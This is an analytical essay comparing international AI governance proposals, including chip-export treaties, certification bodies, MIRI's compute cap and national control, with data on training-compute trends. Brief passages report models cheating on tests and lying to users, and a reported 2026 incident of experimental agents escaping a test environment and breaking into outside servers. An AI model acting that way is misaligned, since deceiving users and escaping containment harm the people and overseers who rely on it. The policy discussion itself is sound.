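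Making access to chips conditional on following the standards is much better at making a state uncompetitive than at making it safe. The threat of losing access should worry a government that wants a leading AI industry more than one that only wants an adequate model for cyberattacks and already has the chips to train it. The threat also works best before anyone carries it out, because a state still expecting its next delivery has something to lose.

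### Why suppliers would refuse a sale

The producing countries need their own reasons to turn customers away. Belfield argues that the present controls hold mainly because these countries worry about China's capabilities and because American allies want to stay close to the United States. He expects another reason to grow as the producing countries regulate frontier AI at home. None of them would want to supply a compute haven, a state that attracts AI developers by leaving large-scale development unregulated. A haven would take business from the countries with rules, and an accident or theft there could harm them too. Once the arrangement existed, other states would join to keep their access to chips, even if they disliked the idea.

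This is a plausible account of what governments want, but chip companies would lose sales. A haven is also an easy case, because it openly advertises its lack of rules. It would be harder to refuse a friendly country that has passed a law but enforces it badly, and that wants to spend billions of dollars on chips.

The structure of the chip industry makes it easier for exporters to keep refusing sales, because they supply different steps in making an advanced AI chip, from American design through Dutch lithography machines to Taiwanese fabrication. A Dutch lithography company does not make processors, so it cannot sell the ones that Washington has refused to license. The exporters would still have to watch firms that compete at the same step, such as Samsung and Intel in fabrication, since one firm could make a sale that another had refused.

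The same structure concentrates power in whoever decides where the finished chips can be sold. The United States can block a sale of Nvidia chips on its own. If it allows one, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could stop it only by threatening their own companies' largest customers.

### An organisation that certifies states

An older proposal addresses some of these gaps. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. It would assess whether a country has put the international standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them, which is the judgment the chip treaty needs. Belfield contrasts the IAIO with his own agency, which would monitor companies and data centres, but he regards the difference as one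 of degree.

Civil aviation is the main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to these big markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

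For AI, the equivalent of the landing ban would be an import ban, under which certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Certified countries could also control chip exports, but Trager and colleagues treat this as optional. They expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but not to guarantee a sale, since exporters could still refuse for other reasons. Buyers could therefore rely less on certification than if a favorable verdict obliged exporters to sell.

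An import ban could put pressure on states that a chip ban would not. A state denied new chips could still sell AI services abroad for years using the chips it already had, and a country that made its own chips could ignore the exporters. Both would suffer if the large markets closed to them. But an import ban would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer can count chips in a crate but cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control frameworks would have to develop to deal with this.

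Countries usually fail to impose sanctions because each wants others to bear the cost. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law in order to be certified. A member that went on trading with an uncertified state would then risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. By contrast, Belfield names no penalty for a member that sells chips to a state it should have refused.

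The idea's inventors point out a weakness. If a country with an important market left, others might prefer trading with it to keeping their certificates, and a few departures could lead to many more. The United States is clearly such a country for a treaty on chips.

The evidence that this kind of arrangement works is encouraging but thin. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found international treaties were much more likely to have their intended effects if they had a trade component. They also report that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, so the ICAO accounts for only part of the decline. Their other example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists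 of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that the threat of economic isolation can get laws passed, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

Trager and colleagues think that chip restrictions based on an agreed international standard would probably be legal under world trade rules. Those rules allow a government to restrict trade to protect life and health or its essential security, provided that it does not discriminate arbitrarily. The government may have to show that the restriction helps to achieve its aim and that no milder measure is reasonably available. A chip ban that exempted the exporting countries' allies would be harder to defend.

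### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee, starts from the same group of chip-producing countries as Belfield. Under his plan, the United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other members, especially poorer ones, and coordinating export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to both advanced chips and frontier AI models.

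O'Keefe proposes a broader penalty than Belfield does. He would extend the controls to the weights of dangerous models and to large amounts of cloud computing, which would prevent violators from renting chips abroad. To detect breaches, the central organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services. Those states would also use law enforcement and diplomacy to correct breaches.

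O'Keefe relies much more on benefit sharing to hold the agreement together. It compensates countries for the cost of regulation and for accepting restrictions, and it could take the form of cheap access to frontier models, reserved computing capacity, help with training specialists, or cash. He wants the countries that would receive the benefits to help write the terms from the beginning. But he also warns that a badly designed benefit could destabilise the agreement, if a state could collect chips or model weights and then leave and keep them. As with the frozen fleet, a member that has received a data centre can use it for years after leaving, but it can lose access to a model running in another country the same day. The safest benefits for the group are therefore the ones that leave the recipient most dependent, and poorer countries may not find them attractive.

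O'Keefe expects the arrangement to begin as something like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. As the arrangement became more important, the allies might want formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members. Belfield's agreement would need such procedures too, since its buyers would otherwise depend on decisions made in Washington.

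He is more doubtful than Belfield about the nuclear comparison. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so refusing to supply them hurts many people unconnected to dangerous models. He also thinks the scheme would work best if private companies did most frontier development and their governments regulated them in good faith. A government is a poor judge of compliance if it is building frontier AI for its own armed forces or protecting a national champion.

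### The nuclear suppliers' record

Nuclear exporters have used conditional access for decades, and their experience is the closest thing to a test of it. They began with a weak condition, in Article III of the NPT, which let a country outside the treaty import one reactor under inspection and run another without inspection. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They were slow to agree on a stricter condition, known as full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer accepts inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The archive entry *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023) summarises notes from around 1991, when Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had adopted the stricter condition but the group was still looking for a common policy.

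A group of nuclear exporters agreed on a common policy in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, 22 years after the NPT entered into force. Under the policy, published in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not authorise nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon State unless it has an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. They exempted existing contracts and allowed an exception for supplies essential to the safety of existing plants. Each member could still add its own conditions.

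Even this rule requires less than the Secure Chips Agreement. Exporters have to check only whether the buyer has brought a safeguards agreement into force, which anybody can look up, and don't have to judge how well the buyer has behaved. The rule also wasn't adopted everywhere. A United Nations paper (2005) shows that the Zangger Committee, the exporters' group attached to the NPT, still asked buyers outside the treaty for safeguards only on the items supplied. Thirteen years after Warsaw, the committee was still discussing full-scope safeguards.

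The Nuclear Suppliers Group then made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT and kept a military nuclear programme. The process began with a joint statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in July 2005, and the United States drafted the exemption. When the group met on 22 August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected that the deal would undermine the NPT, according to WILPF, a peace campaign group. Almost half the members proposed changes, about 50 in all. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that it adopted a revised text on 6 September. It did so by consensus, so any of the six objecting countries could have blocked the exemption.

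In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from military ones and put the civilian sites under IAEA safeguards, according to the archive summary *India NSG Exemption* (2008). It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and not to pass on the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. But the waiver's final text did not directly mention what would happen if India tested another bomb, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported.

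This offers some support for conditional access. The restrictions had hurt India enough that it spent three years negotiating their removal and accepted new inspections in return. Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). Each supplier could also still refuse to sell, because the exemption did not change national positions.

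Still, India did not meet the condition. The suppliers changed it for India, a large country with fast-growing demand for energy, sixteen years after adopting it. The journalist Varadarajan (2008) wrote that India's economy had become "a magnet for global commercial interests". The United States, which had strategic and commercial reasons to want India as a partner, pressed for the change.

A chip agreement would face the same temptation, and a buyer seeking an exemption would have fewer sellers to persuade, one of them far more important than the rest. The penalty would take effect within two or three years instead of decades, so a refused state might give way sooner than India did, but it would also start lobbying sooner. Rich and strategically useful buyers would be best placed to win exemptions. They can also afford the largest data centres, and the agency most needs to supervise their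 training runs.

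## Rival proposals: a treaty cap on compute, standards without chip sanctions, and national control

Belfield assumes that companies can keep building frontier AI if regulators supervise them closely enough, and that states will accept this supervision in return for chips. Both assumptions have critics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believe nobody can yet make the most advanced systems safe, so they want governments to stop the largest training runs. Other researchers support common standards but would rely mainly on trade, market access or reputation to spread them. The US government would keep both the chips and the rules under national control, and many American analysts at least partly agree.

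### A treaty that caps training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely. The halt might last decades.

Scher and colleagues start their case with how developers train a model. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of weights automatically, and no engineer can read the result well enough to know why the model made a choice or what it would do in a new situation. Models already cheat on tests and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Engineers usually learn from such failures, but a method for controlling AI would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to overpower humanity, because there would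 be no second attempt. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strong precautions against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

This directly challenges the agency. Belfield's regulator reviews a safety case before a training run, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, an honest regulator would have to reject every safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. Belfield's strictest rules would allow that. In practice, though, the regulator would be deciding one application at a time, with a company waiting and competitors abroad moving ahead, whereas a treaty would settle the question in advance.

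MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above a limit of, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By Belfield's estimate, training GPT-4 took 20 times the upper limit, and his own threshold for notifying a regulator is 100 times that limit. People could keep using existing models, even those trained above the limit.

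A limit on new models alone would leave companies free to keep improving old ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore adds a ban on more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a finished model. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. The developer could go ahead if the officials did not respond within 30 days, but the officials could extend that deadline as often as they liked. They could also demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

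The plan controls chips as well as training runs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. The annotated draft gives governments 120 days after the treaty enters into force to arrange the move. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A university with a cluster just under the chip limit could therefore run small experiments without monitoring, but could hardly break the training limit before its chips were obsolete.

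Governments would also have to find the advanced AI chips that companies already own. Belfield's treaty mainly controls future sales, so a state cut off from new chips would keep the ones it has. Scher and colleagues consider this unacceptable because today's chips might be enough to train a dangerous system, even if they later become a small share of the world's total. They argue that asking owners to volunteer their chips would not work either, since Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some. Intelligence services and police would instead trace sales records, look for unusual power consumption and follow up tips from whistleblowers.

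#### Limits on research

The most controversial part of the plan is a ban on research into better ways of training frontier models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a result that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty began would take 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and anyone could then reproduce it without telling the authorities. Eventually an ordinary computer would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold.

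The ban would also cover research that might help evade monitoring, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

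A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Inspectors can count servers, but a researcher can work out a better method on paper and keep it secret for years. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research" but consider it necessary. Their reasoning is also a problem for Belfield's proposal, which includes no such ban and would raise the compute threshold over time, even as better methods let each operation achieve more.

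#### Who would decide, and how they would enforce the ban

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties so that the council can change the rules quickly, though it could admit others. The annotated draft has a more conventional structure, with an International Superintelligence Agency and a 15-member council. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and members elected by region would fill the other ten. The council would take most decisions by majority vote, and no member would have a veto.

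A council of only the United States and China would protect both from being outvoted, but other countries would have to accept limits they had no part in setting. On the larger council, a majority could overrule either government about its own data centres, which neither is likely to accept.

The coalition would treat states that stayed out much as Belfield's exporters would treat a state that failed its assessment, by refusing them advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Economic sanctions and visa bans could follow. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues don't specify those means, but they compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Belfield's treaty has no penalty beyond the loss of chips.

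The reward for joining also differs. A state that complies with Belfield's safeguards can buy chips and train ever larger models. Under the MIRI plan, it can use its chips to run existing models and train small ones. The two countries with the most to gain from frontier AI would have to give up the most valuable use of their hardware, so they would need to fear AI much more than they would under Belfield's plan. China would also have to help found the arrangement, whereas Belfield's plan starts with the chip-producing countries and could admit China later as a buyer.

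#### Related plans and the authors' doubts

Scher and colleagues group their plan with two other proposals from 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the running of a system at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He wants to keep powerful AI tools while preventing systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and autonomy. The "pause button" proposal by Ramiah and colleagues would give governments a lasting ability to stop dangerous training, through licences, records of who holds the hardware, and limits built into chips. It resembles the on-chip mechanisms in Belfield's plan, but its main purpose is to make a halt possible.

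Aguirre's cap on running AI systems addresses a gap that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their plan. They leave inference unrestricted because controlling it would require far more intrusive monitoring, but they accept that governments would need to control it once somebody had trained a model that was dangerous to run or could automate much of AI research. A model that could automate much of AI research may not be far off. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude that evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much it would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

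Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but would become weaker with each year of delay. They also worry about leaving the chips in existence, because a country that abandoned the treaty could start a forbidden training run in its own data centres almost at once. If governments had scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The annotated draft describes its thresholds as guesses.

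The two MIRI texts also differ on how to begin. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The annotated draft recommends against smaller steps that merely keep a later halt possible, because the situation may not become clearer until it is too late. Belfield's argument for today's export controls is that they preserve an option in this way.

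A common criticism is that rivals won't restrain themselves. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was observing it, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. The MIRI plan assumes that the parties distrust each other, and verification could help with Washington's concern. Verification does much less to address Beijing's concern, because a country that is behind can believe its rival is complying and still resent being frozen in second place. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they are counting on leaders to change their minds about the danger.

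### Common standards without a chip treaty

Critics of the nuclear comparison often prefer one with banking. Shlomit Wagman, in Fortune (2026), argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and verifiable tests, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Banks also compete across borders, and no single bank can keep criminal money out of the system. Governments responded by creating the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which backs its standards with real consequences. Wagman's contrast, like Kozyulin's objection to the nuclear comparison, fits finished models better than the largest training runs.

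#### A financial watchdog as the model

Robert Trager, who helped design the International AI Organization in 2023, now bases a proposal largely on the FATF. Writing in Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but he suggests a treaty may not be necessary. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and he thinks governments could set up an AI body the same way within months.

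The members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. For example, they might ban deploying models that pose serious biological risks, or require companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. They might allow an AI to develop its own successor only under strict supervision, and only if people could stop the process. The body would certify countries that met the standards and publicly list those that did not. It would not inspect companies, but firms that rent out computing power would supply some data, and leading developers could agree to share more.

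In finance, much of the pressure comes from banks. When the FATF blacklists a country, FATF members must apply extra checks to transactions with that country. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business there. The FATF's membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The FATF can also move quickly. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

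Trager would create similar pressure by asking members to trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. As in the 2023 plan, members could refuse imports that relied on AI from a badly regulated country. They could also refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands might withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory.

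Trager's plan therefore includes chip sanctions and is closer to Belfield's than the comparison with banking suggests. But Belfield's main penalty is withholding chips, and his plan needs a treaty among the exporters before it can work. Trager treats chip sanctions as one penalty among several, and his body could begin assessing countries before anyone had agreed to withhold chips. He also expects China and the United States to join if their trading partners do. The earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues was stricter in one respect, since it discussed making import and export restrictions a requirement for certification.

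The banking model may not transfer easily to AI. Banks obey because they fear fines and need dollars. AI companies would face the same pressure only if a powerful government punished them for dealing with a listed country. The most obvious candidate is the United States, which also has the most AI companies to regulate.

Trager adds that officials could check whether a country had adopted the standards by reading its laws, without sending anyone to California. Reading the laws would confirm adoption, but it would not reveal whether a company is hiding a dangerous training run, which Belfield's audits and chip monitoring are meant to detect.

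#### Using markets instead of chips

Countries with no chips to withhold can still restrict access to their markets. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU jointly admit AI products only if the developer has tested them before deployment and undergone independent audits. This would put pressure directly on companies, including American ones, whether or not Washington agreed. If enough countries took part, companies that refused would lose a lot of sales.

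Under a market rule, a company could still cause harm before it has anything to sell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes an incident, reported in July 2026, in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for AI developers. A market rule could prevent such an accident only if it also covered unreleased models, which would require giving auditors access to a company's internal work. Belfield's rules apply earlier, from the moment a company plans a large training run.

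The scientists' letter of October 2026 focuses on this stage of development. It asks companies to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from outside networks by default. An international body would then develop standards for giving such models more access, including to the internet. Companies would have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

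The letter gives the body no legal power over companies. The signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough, according to a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia, so governments would presumably have to make reporting compulsory under their own laws. Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compares the idea to air accident investigation, which lets the whole industry learn from one airline's mistake. He told the broadcaster ABC that countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulation, according to the news site Arab48.

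Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures and doesn't think they are evidence of an existential threat. The letter's practical advice applies even if he is right, since better isolation is also a sensible response to poor engineering. Walsh thinks basic measures, such as isolating test environments and giving AI systems fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches.

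A body of this kind would ask much less of governments than Belfield's agency. It could also deal with dangerous models that needed little compute, because its standards would apply to how a company runs a model, regardless of how many chips trained it. But it would do nothing to prevent a company from training a dangerous model or a government from ignoring the standards.

#### Several bodies at once

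The Carnegie Endowment prefers a loose set of overlapping bodies to a single agency. One clear advantage is that the failure of one body need not stop the others. Belfield's plan is more fragile because it would lose most of its leverage if the United States withdrew.

Many such bodies now exist. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) describes AI principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency), and a G7 process on AI. In July 2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organisation with 38 member countries, which promises to help developing countries use AI. States join these bodies for practical help, influence or a good reputation, and can usually ignore the parts they dislike. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted its recommendation, for instance, but have carried it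 out unevenly, particularly on transparency and accountability.

MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want American and Chinese experts to exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risks, and to leave chip export controls to other negotiations. They expect more progress if nobody has to make binding promises or trade concessions. Each country would adopt a practice only if it found it useful, so there would be no compliance to enforce. This might work for accidents that both governments want to avoid, but it protects neither if the other decides that a dangerous model is worth the risk.

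One argument for standards, drawn from the history of the internet, is that they would serve American interests. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, points out that the US government controlled the internet's central directory of names and addresses for about three decades and rarely misused that control. One exception, when the George W. Bush administration blocked the .xxx domain for pornography, helped Russia and China argue for moving control elsewhere. The government gave up control of the directory in 2016, after the system had matured along American lines.

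Pyzyk thinks the United States would gain more lasting influence over AI by shaping its standards than by restricting chips, because chip restrictions cannot stop people from spreading and running less advanced models. Supporters of a chip treaty should also be worried that other countries are unlikely to regard American decisions about chips as impartial for long, given how much mistrust blocking one internet domain caused.

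### National control

Supporters of national control regard advanced AI chips and models as sources of economic and military strength, and they see no reason to let an international body decide who may have them. According to Perfil, the Trump administration believes that regulation slows innovation and that the United States must not fall behind China. *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI* (Lagardien, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

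The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives a fuller version of this position. It calls for tightening controls on chip exports to rivals and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Partner countries would build their economies on American technology instead of Chinese. The plan includes no global regulator, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the national institute since renamed CAISSI, would evaluate frontier models for security risks.

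#### The safety argument for keeping a lead

The best case for this approach takes the dangers of AI into account. A country needs a large lead over its rivals before it can slow down to fix a problem. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to strengthen the US position in later negotiations. To prepare for a slowdown, they would first decide at what point automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also recommend developing verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements if needed.

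Slowing down might also shrink the United States' lead over China less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid the cost of failed experiments. If American companies held each new model back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay about the same. Limiting how much compute American companies use would reduce their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

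Scher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The two estimates start from a similar gap, but ChinaTalk expects Chinese progress to slow when there is less American work to copy. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but a halt lasting decades would give Chinese companies time to do the research themselves. ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports national safety rules without showing that one country could achieve what MIRI wants. It also relies partly on China being short of chips.

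#### Who would control the companies

People who favour national control disagree about how much power the government should have over AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan while working in the White House, opposes both nationalisation and a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that a government project might have to exclude foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of the researchers at leading companies. He also argues that a licensing agency would have to understand an enormous range of risks, and that both industry and its opponents would try to influence it. He would let private organisations do much of the verifying of companies' safety claims.

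Ball's objections would apply even more strongly to an international licensing body. Belfield's proposal avoids some of them by covering only the largest training runs and leaving approval to national regulators. But it still depends on regulators strong enough to refuse a company permission, and Ball does not want any single body to have that much power.

The US government has already intervened more forcefully than talk of free competition suggests. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this way of regulating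 less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law, and they want Congress to create an expert agency with clear rules.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take more control of AI. He argues that governments have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and that they will do the same with AI systems that can attack critical infrastructure. He thinks many of the security concerns are justified but fears that officials will give the most powerful systems to intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees. Without an international regulator, nobody outside the country could check how those agencies or appointees used them.

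#### The limits of acting alone

National rules cannot protect a country from a dangerous model developed somewhere else. American evaluators can test models that American companies give them, but they have no right to examine one in Beijing. The Action Plan proposes to stay ahead of China and deny it the best chips. This may delay a Chinese accident, but it gives China no reason to take precautions.

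Refusing to join international bodies may also weaken the American position that national control is supposed to protect. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn that China is gaining support in developing countries by presenting itself as a generous partner in AI governance. If its standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models abroad and American companies will face higher costs. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in and shape international frameworks.

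National control and Belfield's agency would use the same chips and depend on many of the same exporting countries. The important difference is what a buyer must do to get the chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would require buyers to meet published safety standards, while under national control the exporting government can consider whatever it likes, such as a military alliance, a trade deal or a promise not to buy Chinese equipment, and can change its mind later. Some people hope that national leverage will eventually lead to an agreement. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger export controls would help the United States if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. But a government that benefits from deciding each sale has a reason not to hand those decisions to an agency.

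### The four positions compared

| Position | Purpose | Members | Enforcement | Use of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-backed agency | Let frontier AI development continue under safety standards | Chip-producing countries first, then any state that complies | Loss of access to new chips | Reward for compliance |
| Treaty cap on compute | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects | Kept in monitored sites, with none sold to non-members |
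| Common standards | Spread safety practices quickly | Any willing states | Public lists, trade or market restrictions, or reputation alone | Optional penalty in Trager's plan, otherwise none |
| National control | Keep a technological lead and manage risks at home | One state and its chosen partners | National law, export licences and informal pressure | Source of advantage and bargaining power |

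## Does compute still decide who can build frontier AI?

Withholding chips makes dangerous AI less likely only if a developer without many chips cannot build it. Belfield makes the "key assumption" that progress will continue to depend largely on compute. He thinks scaling laws will hold, so that training the largest models on more compute and data will keep improving performance reliably. He says his institutions would be much less worthwhile if scaling laws began to fail, if developers could not find enough electricity in one place, if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute a model needs, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

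Limits on electricity supply have not yet stopped companies from building larger data centres, and more compute still produces better models. But algorithms have improved quickly, and at least one leading company has already trained a model across several sites.

### The growth of training compute

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year. Cost has risen more slowly partly because AI chips have improved, with performance per dollar rising about 49% a year since 2023.

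The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, five times Belfield's threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from the Grok 4 figure, a run would reach Belfield's projection for 2030, 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, in a little under four years.

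Companies are building data centres for much larger training runs. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, ten times the figure for Grok 4. A developer with 1,000 H100s would need about 410 years to do the same.

This growth will probably slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute, so the largest runs must take a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading companies could still take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the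 end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

Developers also need chips to test ideas before a large training run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI summarises. A developer with few chips can do only a small final run, and also has fewer chances to learn how to make that run efficient.

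### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

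Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then improve particular skills through post-training. Until recently, they used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through a problem at length. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

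OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI therefore regarded GPT-5 as a temporary exception. Companies were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon make up much of total training compute, and after that they could increase it only by increasing the total. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

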